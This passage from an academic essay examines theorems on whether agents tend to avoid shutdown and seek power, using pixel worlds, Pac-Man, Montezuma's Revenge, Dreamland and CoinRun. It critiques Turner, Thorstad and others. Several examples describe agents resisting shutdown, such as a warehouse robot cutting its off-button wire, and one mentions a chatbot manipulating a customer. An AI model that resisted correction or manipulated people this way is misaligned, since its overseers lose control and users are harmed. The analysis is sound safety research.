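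In intermediate cases, the agent can still make m of its three remaining moves before it goes dead. Going dead then allows 2^m histories and staying on allows 8, so the share of strict rankings that favour staying on is 8/(8 + 2^m).

| Moves left after shutdown begins | Histories after shutdown | Share that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/2 |

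The even split holds only if the agent keeps all its moves after shutdown. If it loses any, the tendency returns, even though the objective is still defined over action-observation histories. A designer therefore can't escape the theorems merely by letting the objective depend on actions, because a shutdown that works usually ends the agent's ability to act.

### Records and reversible worlds

The even split can also appear when the utility function's domain leaves out actions. Suppose one corner of the screen always displays the agent's last move, even when the two pixels are frozen. The observations now contain the actions, so each side has eight observation histories and the tendency disappears. Any utility function over action-observation histories can be rewritten as one over observation histories by including the actions in the observations.

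A world's physics could preserve a record of the agent's actions instead. This could happen if two different pasts never led to the same present and the agent saw the complete state of the world. Each command the agent sends to a disconnected motor might leave a slightly different pattern of heat in the wires. The final state would then reveal every command, including the useless ones, and a reward on final states could distinguish them. If the agent has equally many commands available on both sides of the choice, both sides will also have equally many final states.

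Both conditions are necessary. If the agent sees only the screen, the heat in the wires doesn't affect its observations, and the observation histories go back to 8 against 1. It also isn't enough for the agent to be able to undo each move. On the live screen in the pixel world, flipping the same pixel again cancels the first flip, but two different sequences of flips can still lead to the same image.

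### Worlds with chance

All of these counts are for a world where the agent's moves fully determine what happens. When chance also plays a part, comparing the number of outcomes is not enough, because swapping outcomes can reassign probabilities among them but can't change the probabilities' values.

Suppose that flipping pixel 1 first also switches on one of three lamps at random, and flipping pixel 2 first switches on one of two other lamps at random. Flipping pixel 1 first is now a lottery over three observation histories, each with probability 1/3, while every option on the live side is a lottery over two histories, each with probability 1/2. No permutation turns three probabilities of 1/3 into two of 1/2, so the live side doesn't contain a copy of the frozen side, and the theorem doesn't apply to this choice.

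No general result covers action-observation histories when the world involves chance. The even split does not always hold, as a world in which the agent moves only twice shows. If the agent freezes the screen with its first move, it can still choose between two second moves that have no effect, each of which leads to one history for certain. If it stays live, a lamp glows red or green with equal probability after its second move, so each of the two second moves leads to one of two histories. There are six histories in all, two that the agent can reach for certain and two pairs in which each history has a probability of one half.

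If one history has a value of 1 and the other five have a value of 0, there are six variants, one for each history that could be the valuable one. Freezing is better in the two variants where the valuable history is on the frozen side. Staying live is better in the other four, because the agent can then get an even chance of the valuable history, while freezing gives it no chance.

Now give four histories a value of 1 and two a value of 0. There are fifteen ways to place the two zeros:

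- In one variant both zeros are on the frozen side, and staying live is better.
- In four variants each live pair has one zero, so the live side offers only an even chance of 1, while the frozen side offers 1 for certain. Freezing is better.
- In the other ten variants the agent can be certain of 1 on either side.

Freezing is favoured four to one. Which choice is favoured now depends on the objective's values, so no theorem about every orbit can favour either choice in this world. Chance makes the live side attractive when good outcomes are rare, but unattractive when the agent could get one for certain.

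### Who decides what counts as a different outcome?

A broader objection is that the theorems may depend on how somebody chooses to describe the world, since in these examples adding a record of inert actions can remove the tendency.

Turner addresses this objection in *MDPs are not subjective* and quotes a critic's example. A student writes about everything they do in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state. The possible states form a tree that branches equally at every point, so the critic concludes that all states have the same POWER.

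The pixel world shows the same effect. With independent uniform rewards on the final states and γ approaching 1, POWER is 2/3 after the agent flips pixel 2 and 1/2 after it freezes the screen, the same values as for R1 and shutdown in the maze. If we add a log that records every move, including those with no effect, the agent can reach eight final states whether it has flipped pixel 2 or frozen the screen. Its POWER is then 8/9 in both cases, the average of the highest of eight draws.

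A different description could even reverse the tendency, as the five separate ways of being off would in the maze. Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state. A modeller could claim that this state is really 5 googolplex different states that look alike (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros).

Turner replies that the modeller isn't free to choose the Markov decision process. A trained agent's policy takes an encoded state, such as a camera image or a game screen, and produces an encoded action, such as a number sent to a motor. These two encodings and the task's dynamics determine the process, provided that what the agent sees next depends only on its current input and action. The claim about 5 googolplex ghost states is therefore a factual claim about the agent's encoding, and it implies that designers could write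 reward functions that treat those states differently. Turner accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die at once, but it's false for Pac-Man.

The reply works for an agent whose design is known, but different reasonable designs can give different answers. A designer could connect the pixel agent to a sensor that reports only "live" or "frozen" at the end. Each side then has a single final state, and the tendency disappears, although the screen behaves as before. The theorems can still give a definite prediction for each design, but applying them to future agents also requires predicting which encodings their designers will use.

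Adding a log that influences nothing, like the unread blog, doesn't change which moves are best under any existing objective, since an objective that ignored the log before still ignores it. It would seem absurd if such a log determined whether an agent with a given objective had a reason to avoid shutdown, and it doesn't. The log does change the set of variants in the objective's orbit. Permutations that previously shuffled values among images now also shuffle them among entries that differ only in the record of useless moves, and most of the resulting objectives depend on that record.

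The pixel world still gives 2/3 if we count only objectives that ignore the log, but it gives 1/2 if we count every objective over the enlarged states. Both counts are correct for different classes of goals, and the mathematics doesn't determine which class to use. The first class seems closer to the goals that designers would try to give an agent, because somebody who wants a robot to clean a floor has no reason to reward it for a particular sequence of commands to a disconnected motor.

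To equalise the two sides, the log must also keep registering different choices after shutdown, which would make it very unusual. Ordinary records depend on the agent's ability to act, so they tend to preserve the difference between being on and being off. A student who dies stops blogging, and a security camera films a dismantled robot doing nothing, whatever the robot would have chosen.

A sales chatbot comes closer to the exceptional case. Suppose its state is the full text of a conversation, and it can keep adding messages after the customer has closed the window. Nothing the customer does can reduce the number of texts it can write, so there is no general tendency to favour one kind of message over another. But suppose the state also includes the customer's bank balance, and the chatbot's reward is the amount the customer pays. The best text for that reward might be highly manipulative,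 even if there is no tendency across all possible rewards, including those that depend on messages nobody reads.

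## Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge: decision rules that need not be optimal

The counts for the maze and the pixel world assume an agent that always picks its best option. Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption. A counting argument still works, however well or badly the agent chooses, as long as reshuffling the values in its goal would move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

### Two swaps in Pac-Man

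Pac-Man is at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these are the only three outcomes, and his utility function gives them the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Utility function | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| u, with ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
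| u, with ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |
| v | 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| v, with ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| v, with ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |

Dying is best only under u and v. In each, swapping the ghost's value with that of either fruit makes survival best. These swaps produce four different utility functions, so each death-favouring function has two survival-favouring counterparts not shared with the other.

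The real game has far more than two ways to survive. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one state-based reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal for an agent that maximises average reward, though they don't calculate the figure.

### What makes a rule retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision rule by its choice probabilities so that they can cover agents that don't optimise. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when the rule's parameter is θ. The parameter is usually a utility function, but it can be anything that permutations can rearrange. In Pac-Man, let A be the ghost and B the two fruits.

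A rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ reverses every choice of A. That is, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ),

where φθ is the parameter after the permutation. At least as many members of every orbit then favour B as favour A.

*Multiple retargetability* gives a stronger ratio. Let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration. A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet these conditions:

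1. Whenever a member of the orbit makes A more likely than B, each of the n permutations turns it into a parameter that makes B more likely than A.
2. All the parameters that result belong to Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit that favour A.

By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then has at least n times as many members favouring B as favouring A. To prove this, suppose k members of an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k different parameters, because a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. All k favour B and belong to Θ. Each of the other permutations, φ₂ to φₙ, gives another k in the same way. No parameter appears in two of these batches, so at least n × k members favour B. In Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which gives the four rows that end in "Right".

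The ratio depends on the condition that different permutations give different results, as a counterexample in an appendix shows. Its rule chooses the ghost when the values of the ghost, the cherry and the apple are, in that order, (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and chooses a fruit under the other three orderings. Swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's always reverses the choice. But the ghost–cherry swap turns (1, 3, 2) into (3, 1, 2), and the ghost–apple swap turns (2, 1, 3) into the same ordering, so the orbit splits three to three instead of four to two.

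The theorem also depends on the set Θ. If Pac-Man's designers would only ever use u or v, all the swapped versions fall outside Θ, so the theorem doesn't apply and Pac-Man dies every time.

### Rules that look only at expected utility

Many rules meet the conditions automatically. A rule is *EU-determined* if its choice probabilities depend only on the number of available options and their expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the n-to-one result given for the pixel world, where B contains n copies of A, holds for every EU-determined rule.

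The reason is that an EU-determined rule behaves the same way if options and utilities trade places together. Let φ swap A with its copy φA inside B, and let u now be any utility function under which the rule favours A. Then

p(B | φu) ≥ p(φA | φu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(φA | u) = p(A | φu).

The two "≥" signs hold because B includes φA, and an agent is at least as likely to choose something from a set as from part of it. So under φu the agent is more likely to choose from B than from A. The argument has the same structure as the one for the maze, with probabilities of choice in place of the best totals the agent can collect.

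The options are outcome lotteries, as in the pixel world, so an outcome can again be a whole trajectory. The trajectories in Turner and Tadepalli's example list only states. The theorem also allows trajectories that include the agent's actions, but the copies may then exist in both directions, as they did for the frozen and live screens. An agent that looks for a good-enough action-observation history therefore has no more tendency to keep the screen live than one that looks for the best. When the agents choose among observation histories instead, both have the eight-to-one tendency. In these cases, the tendency depends more on what the objective ranges over than on how hard the agent optimises it.

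### Six ways to choose

The table shows how several rules behave under the six orderings of 10, 5 and 0.

| Rule | Orderings where a fruit is more likely | Orderings where the ghost is more likely | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisfice with threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
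| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that picks the worst outcome avoids the ghost as often as one that picks the best, because minimising u is the same as maximising −u. *Boltzmann choice*, here at a temperature of 1, makes each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. It picks the outcome with utility 10 about 99.3% of the time.

A *satisficer* chooses at random among the outcomes that reach a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. If the ghost is worth 0, Pac-Man always survives. Otherwise the ghost and one fruit qualify, and he has an even chance of getting either. The two-to-one theorem holds because two of the six orderings favour a fruit and none favours the ghost, but the other four are ties. Turner and Tadepalli's caption says that two thirds of the orderings strictly favour a fruit under this rule as well,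 but the entries in their table give one third. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 behaves like the maximiser, and one with a threshold of 0 behaves like random choice.

Averaged over the six orderings, the chance of being killed by the ghost is exactly one third under every rule except the last. An EU-determined rule that always picks something can't favour any outcome across the whole orbit, so each of the three has the same average chance. Less demanding rules spread the chance of death more evenly across the orderings without changing the average. This count therefore gives no reason to expect a satisficing agent to be more willing to shut down than a maximising one.

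The result also covers agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options, and *quantilisers*, which choose at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. For quantilisers, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result only when the base distribution is uniform. They conjecture that it also holds if no option in A has a higher base probability than any option in B. A quantiliser whose base distribution is the behaviour of cautious people could fail that condition, because cautious people may rarely choose options that require taking control.

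Random choice counts as retargetable from the ghost to the fruits, even though the utility function has no influence on it, because no parameter makes the ghost more likely than the fruits and so there is nothing to reverse. A rule that always goes right is retargetable for the same reason. The parameter also doesn't have to describe a goal. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five different parameters, and Pac-Man survives under all five.

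The rule that always picks the ghost, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", is the exception. No permutation of the utility function changes its choice, so it isn't retargetable, and the theorem gives no reason to expect survival.

A learner can fall anywhere between the stubborn rule and the maximiser. Suppose an agent repeatedly tries the five actions in *Montezuma's Revenge* and gets a fixed reward for each. It usually takes the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it explores one of the others. After T trials, it has learned the best action with probability at least

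1 − (1 − ε/4)^T.

For ε = 0.1 and T = 100, that is about 92%. Turner and Tadepalli prove that after 100 trials this learner is 4-retargetable from any one action to the other four, just like an agent that knows the rewards from the start. With no exploration and low initial estimates for the other actions, it might never try them, and would then be no more retargetable than the rule that always picks the ghost.

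Under all of these rules, the agent chooses among outcomes it knows how to bring about. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing an outcome at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. If Pac-Man moved at random at every step, he would probably soon run into a ghost. The theorem therefore has little bearing on an agent that can't carry out the plans needed to reach the outcome it chooses.

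### Counting screens in Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare and require long sequences of actions. According to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), each of its three levels has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors.

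Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent whose reward depends only on the final screen leaves this room within 1,000 steps. A screen may not show the game's full state, so this case, unlike the maze, doesn't assume that the agent always knows which state it is in.

The agent can reach some of the possible final screens only by leaving the room. These should far outnumber the rest because they include other rooms, more point totals and more combinations of items. Let n be the ratio of the number of these screens to the number of remaining screens, rounded down. If the agent can reach every screen in both groups and picks the best one, then for every reward function, at least n times as many variants lead it to leave as to stay.

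The theorem behind this conclusion is proved, but its application to the game is only semi-formal, because Turner and Tadepalli estimate by eye which group of screens is larger and never compute n. An agent could leave, come back and finish on a screen that it could also have reached without leaving, such as the first room with a door open. Turner and Tadepalli count that screen in the group for staying, so their count can only understate how often agents leave.

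A reward function that gives every screen its own arbitrary value would look like random noise to a person. Designers are more likely to reward a few features. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider an agent that gets a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch and amulet in its final inventory, so the reward function has four adjustable numbers instead of one for every screen.

In the first room, the agent can finish with the key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the four items have different values, they can be ranked in 24 ways. The key ranks first in 6 of these and an item outside the room ranks first in the other 18, so among single-item inventories the ratio is three to one in favor of leaving. Larger inventories are possible only outside the room, so they add reasons to leave. If finishing with nothing is best, most of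 the screens that show an empty inventory also require leaving.

The guaranteed ratio falls from a very large n to 3, although the game and the agent are the same, because permuting four item values produces far fewer goals than permuting the values of all the screens. Counting only the rewards that designers write may therefore give a much weaker guarantee than counting all possible rewards.

### When a learner can't leave the room

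The three-to-one result is for an agent that already knows how to reach every inventory. A learning algorithm first has to find the items.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is an influential learning algorithm from 2015 that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one. Turner and Tadepalli argue that changing the item values can't make it leave the first room. They inferred this from a published score of zero rather than by training a DQN themselves. Picking up the first key earns points, so an agent that scored zero never picked it up, and without the key it couldn't have left the room or collected any other item. If the designers changed what a sword was worth, the agent would receive the same rewards during training and learn the same behaviour.

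*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also reports a score of 0 for DQN after 200 million frames of play. But in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, a version of DQN without an exploration bonus visited two rooms within 50 million frames. It must have found the key at least once, so the claim that DQN never leaves the first room does not hold for every version of the algorithm. The conclusion about retargeting may still be right, because an agent can enter a room once during training without learning to go there whenever the reward favours it.

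The same experiment shows how much exploration matters. With a bonus for unfamiliar situations, the agent saw 15 rooms. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), an agent that received a novelty bonus but none of the game's own rewards found 21 rooms in one run.

Turner and Tadepalli imagine a learner that can explore the three rooms to the right of the first one, which contain a sword. Suppose it stays in the first room when the key is worth more than the sword. If the designers swap the two values, it leaves to get the sword, so it is simply retargetable out of the room. This argument is semi-formal, and the swap is partly redundant in this setting because the learner could also finish with both items, which is better than having the key alone whenever both have positive values. If it could do that reliably, it would leave the first room under all positive values, so the swap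 would be unnecessary.

A less reliable learner might not meet the definition. Suppose that when the sword is worth more, the learner fetches it in a fraction q of training runs and stays in the room in the others. The swap reverses the more likely choice only if q is greater than 1/2. A learner that fetches the sword in only 40% of those runs is more likely to stay whichever item is worth more.

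Turner and Tadepalli must also exclude the reward function that assigns zero to every item. Permuting its four zeros leaves the function unchanged, and a learner that gets no reward tends to stay where it starts. The claim about "most variants" therefore doesn't hold in every orbit for trained agents, because their default behavior also matters.

*Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) comes closer to testing whether a reward can redirect behaviour. The experimenters let agents explore the game without reward, then gave them reward functions, one of which rewarded crossing a particular room. Some agents took a detour to fetch an extra key and opened a different door, which the experimenters counted as a failure. Their method failed in two of five runs, while random network distillation failed in all five, although it had visited almost as many rooms.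 The number of rooms an algorithm discovers therefore doesn't reliably show how precisely a reward can direct it. The experiment didn't compare permuted reward functions, so it doesn't measure retargetability in Turner and Tadepalli's sense.

### From better learners to power-seeking ones

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for the game's starting state and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable learner will stay there. If the designers move the reward to the final state, a weak learner will fail to reach it, while a strong enough one will learn to beat the game. Algorithms that people can direct to many tasks are also more useful, so developers have a reason to build them.

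Turner and Tadepalli predict from this that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will train agents that seek power in the real world under most settings of the reward function. They call part of this reasoning speculative, including the assumption that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals. A separate problem is that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goal at all. These assumptions are needed for the prediction but not for the theorem about retargetable rules.

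The prediction also moves between retargetability, which is a property of the training process, and power-seeking, which is a property of the policy it produces. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish the two. The theorem compares the policies that a process would produce under many parameters, and developers use only one of them. In the abstract of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner writes that an intelligent agent would "very probably" resist correction. Counting parameters alone can't support that probability. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorem to apply to its extensions.

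### Room for a corrigible rule

Turner and Tadepalli list three situations in which their results are not concerning or do not apply. In the first, the AI shares human interests, as when people want a robot mapmaker to protect itself from deactivation. In the second, the decision rule isn't retargetable. In the third, the rule is retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes.

The exclusion for rules over actions is only of limited help to corrigibility. If stopping is one of a robot's five actions, the four-to-one count from the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge* applies, with stopping on the smaller side. The designers would still have to choose one of the minority of rewards that favour stopping, as they would with a goal about outcomes, but they would not have to overcome the advantage that staying on gives an agent pursuing a distant outcome.

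A rule that isn't retargetable looks more promising. Stubbornness gets Pac-Man killed, but it is useful in a robot that always stops when someone presses its button. Retargetability is also relative to the two sets of outcomes being compared. A robot could let its utility function determine which hall it sweeps and still obey the button under every utility function. Theorem 3.6 doesn't rule this out, so an agent can in principle be directable to many tasks without being directable away from shutdown.

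The difficulty is deciding how far the stubbornness has to extend. Suppose the warehouse robot always obeys a press, but makes all its other choices by expected utility. It can finish in the north hall, in the south hall or switched off, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If it leaves the wire alone, a press switches it off, and otherwise it finishes in the better hall. If it cuts the wire, it always finishes in the better hall. Cutting the wire is better whenever that hall is worth more than being off, which is true for four of the six orderings of three different values. Under those four, the robot cuts the wire and no press can reach it, even though it would obey one that did.

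The robot therefore also has to be stubborn about the wire and everything else that could change the chance of a press. A designer who tries to list all these things can miss some, just as a designer who penalizes specific actions can miss that the robot could push a shelf in front of the button instead.

Another general principle would have to cover the cases the list leaves out. Expected utility over final states can't supply it for every goal, because the counting argument for staying on also applies to an agent that only satisfices. A designer can still look for one of the exceptional utility functions, base the choice on something other than expected utility, or include the agent's own actions in the definition of an outcome.

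## The Dreamland problem: what a count over goals says about one agent

Suppose the designers of the maze replace its shutdown state with a large network of new states. From any state in the network, the agent can stay put or move to any other, but can never leave. Nothing it does there affects anyone, because each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. Thorstad calls this network Dreamland. The theorem that favours the right room over the left one now favours Dreamland over both.

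Dreamland needs only three states for the argument to work. If the agent enters at D0 and can go on to D1 and D2, swapping R0 with D0, R1 with D1 and R2 with D2 turns every right-hand option into a Dreamland option. A similar swap works for the left room. By Proposition 6.9, at least as many variants of any reward function favour Dreamland as favour either room, at every discount rate. This result is stronger than the one about avoiding shutdown in the original maze, which held only for average reward.

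A bigger network strengthens the tendency. Outside Dreamland, an agent that maximises average reward can settle only among L1, L2, R1 and R2. A Dreamland of 400 states contains 100 separate blocks of four. Swapping any of these blocks with those four states turns a reward function that favours a room into one that favours Dreamland, so at least 100 times as many variants favour Dreamland as favour a room.

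Turner's reply about Pac-Man's ghost was that a modeller can't invent states that the agent's encoding doesn't contain. That reply doesn't apply here, because the designers would actually build the dream states and the agent could tell them apart.

### Accept Dreamland or give up the count

Thorstad sees two ways for the theorem's defenders to respond, and problems with both. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because designers need only teach their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dream states are and value them about equally, they undermine the original argument. An agent that treats a thousand dream states much like one shutdown state doesn't choose by the number of states, so it no longer matters that shutdown is a single state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second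 reply.

Accepting Dreamland seems less of a problem when we consider that the agents there would be useless. An agent that heads for Dreamland does so whether or not anyone wants it to stop, so it does no work and isn't corrigible. Designers would instead reward a task. If they reward only what happens in the rooms and give every dream state 0, the agent has no reason to enter Dreamland, however large it is. But this argument relies on which goals people would choose rather than on a count of variants.

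In his next objection, Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and shows what happens when shutdown swaps values with another state.

| Values | Shutdown | Start | L0 | L1 | L2 | R0 | R1 | R2 | Best place to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Shutdown and R2 swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | R2 |
| Shutdown and L1 swapped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | L1 |

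These values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. If the agent maximises average reward, staying on is better under 1,210 of them, shutdown is better under 321, and the two tie under 149. The agent in the first row still shuts down, because it acts on its own values and not on the other 1,679 arrangements, which Thorstad calls "motivationally inert".

Goals with the same values rearranged would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts that it could, and compares the agent to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. It isn't plausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two values. Adding blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, raises the number of arrangements to 24, and helping is best in only six of them, but this doesn't make the person any more likely to commit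 a crime.

The analogy assumes that training shapes an agent's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a decent person's. Whether it does is an empirical question, which the theorem can't answer because, as Thorstad acknowledges, its model doesn't include learning.

He also objects that the theorem concerns the wrong step in the argument for catastrophe, because showing that an agent would resist shutdown doesn't show that it would try to disempower humanity. This objection matters less for corrigibility, where resisting shutdown is already the failure.

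### Permuting features instead of states

Turner's later work on realistic objectives offers a way to count goals without giving every dream state its own reward. He permutes the weights on features that designers can observe, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, much as he and Tadepalli did with the four items in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

In his example, an agent starts between two areas. It can settle on a blank square or a triangle on the left, or on a blank square, a circle or a star on the right. If every square has its own reward, the right side contains one copy of the left, which guarantees only that at least as many variants favour right as left. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with blank squares worth 0 and the three shapes worth 5, 2 and 1 in some order. The triangle is worth the most in two of the six orders, so left is better in those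 two and right is better in the other four. Restricting the reward to features therefore strengthens the guarantee here, although it weakened it in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Other features remove the tendency. If the reward has one weight for being on and one for being off, swapping the weights reverses the choice. Half the orbit therefore favours staying on and half favours being off, even if a count over states would favour staying on by 1,000 to one.

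The reward could also be a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, x and y. Suppose the agent can settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1) on the left, and at (1, 0) or (1, 1) on the right. With weights of −1 and −2, left is better, and it remains better if the weights are swapped. If both weights are positive, right is always better. So no claim that holds for every orbit can favour either side.

Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry between states to carry over to features. Relabelling the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then relabelling those. The shape features meet this condition, because swapping the triangle's square with the circle's square has the same effect as swapping the two shapes. The coordinate features don't, because swapping left and right turns an x of −1 into 1, which swapping x with y can't do. The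 permuted weights must also be ones that designers might plausibly use, just as Pac-Man's swapped utility functions had to belong to Θ.

This gives a partial answer to Thorstad. If all 400 dream states share the single feature "asleep", they count once, and enlarging the network doesn't change the count. But the result then depends on the other features. Staying awake wins two to one if there is one weight for being asleep and one for each room, but the count is even if there is one weight for asleep and one for awake. To apply the theorem, we would need to know which features the agent's goal uses.

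Sometimes the signs of the weights in a reward are more informative than a count over goals. Turner considers training an agent to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of its resources at the end. If any weight is positive, he expects a capable learner to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and then has no reason to avoid losing. If they are all zero, it learns nothing. Designers who want a useful agent will normally choose at least one positive weight, and we can predict the result without permuting goals. This is informal reasoning about one version of the game, not a training experiment. With a large enough initial stockpile, even an agent rewarded for ending up with nothing might first build more factories to spend it faster.

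### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training when counting goals. They assume that an agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

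One example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both goals that fit the rewards the agent received. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose the agent enters a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or do something else. Consider a compatible goal under which shutdown is best, and a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to that state. Shutdown gives its reward only once, so if shutdown is best,

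reward for shutdown ≥ V × reward for the recurring state.

If V is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worse than returning to the other state. For example, V is 10 if γ = 0.9 and the agent can stay in the other state from the next step on. If the reward is 30 for shutdown and 2 for the other state, shutdown is worth 30 in total and staying is worth 20, so shutdown is better. After the swap, shutdown is worth 2 and staying is worth 300. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is compatible too, because the agent visited neither state in training. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 99% if n is 99.

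To turn this share into a probability, they assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no rewards are negative, that the discount rate is high, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state that occurred in training. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

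Several of the assumptions favour staying on. The ban on negative rewards excludes goals that would make shutdown attractive, such as one that subtracts 1 for every minute the agent runs. Rewarding shutdown only once also matters. In the maze, shutdown gives its reward at every step, and under that convention the proof would fail for any state that the agent couldn't enter immediately and then stay in.

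The swap also seems to require that the agent could not enter the new region during training. If it could have but didn't, a very large reward there would make its training behaviour suboptimal, and the swapped goal would no longer be compatible.

No training state is reachable, so the training data do not directly constrain any reward that matters to the decision. Krakovna and Kramar have in effect applied the original count to the states that training did not cover. Thorstad's objection therefore applies to the uniform draw. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal, but that goal closely resembled the intended one, and the agent's behaviour in new levels was predictable from its behaviour in the old ones.

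### Complete ignorance about the goal

We could also use the theorems only where we know nothing about an agent's goal. Tarsney asks what we could predict about such an agent. His random agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives every region of possible utility functions some probability, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. He counts an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcome lotteries.

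If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney argues that survival roughly fits this pattern, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. But this requires outcomes that don't distinguish an idle agent from one that has been shut down. If the agent cares about that difference, doing nothing doesn't give it the same outcome as being shut down.

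Many choices fit no such pattern. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict the choice.

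The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they already expected a very good result or had to sacrifice a lot to get it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can come close to such power.

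He mostly leaves preferences about the agent's own actions for later work. An agent might be strongly averse to seeking power, so no instrumental goal could be certain to attract every agent. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction, so a weaker overall tendency might remain.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, includes the agent's choice in the outcome from the start. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires assign each possible world a random value, independent of the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either, much like the even split for action-observation histories in the pixel world. Some biases remain when there are more acts or more stages:

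- If the values follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- In many simple cases, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that keeping them lets it choose between two prizes later, while changing them commits it to one. If all three resulting worlds get their values from the same distribution, keeping them is best two thirds of the time.
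- It tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If it must take today's prize or wait for nine others, today's is the best of the ten only a tenth of the time.

Gallow counts an agent as biased towards an act if the act's probability exceeds 1/n in a choice among n acts, and that probability can still be far below one half. A bias towards acts that lead to more choices does not always protect the agent. If surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice about whether to play, while the safe option ends the game, a random agent that commits to a whole plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

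Gallow grants that an agent biased towards keeping its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change those desires. The bias towards having later choices also agrees with the count over goals for a pixel agent that takes no actions once it is off.

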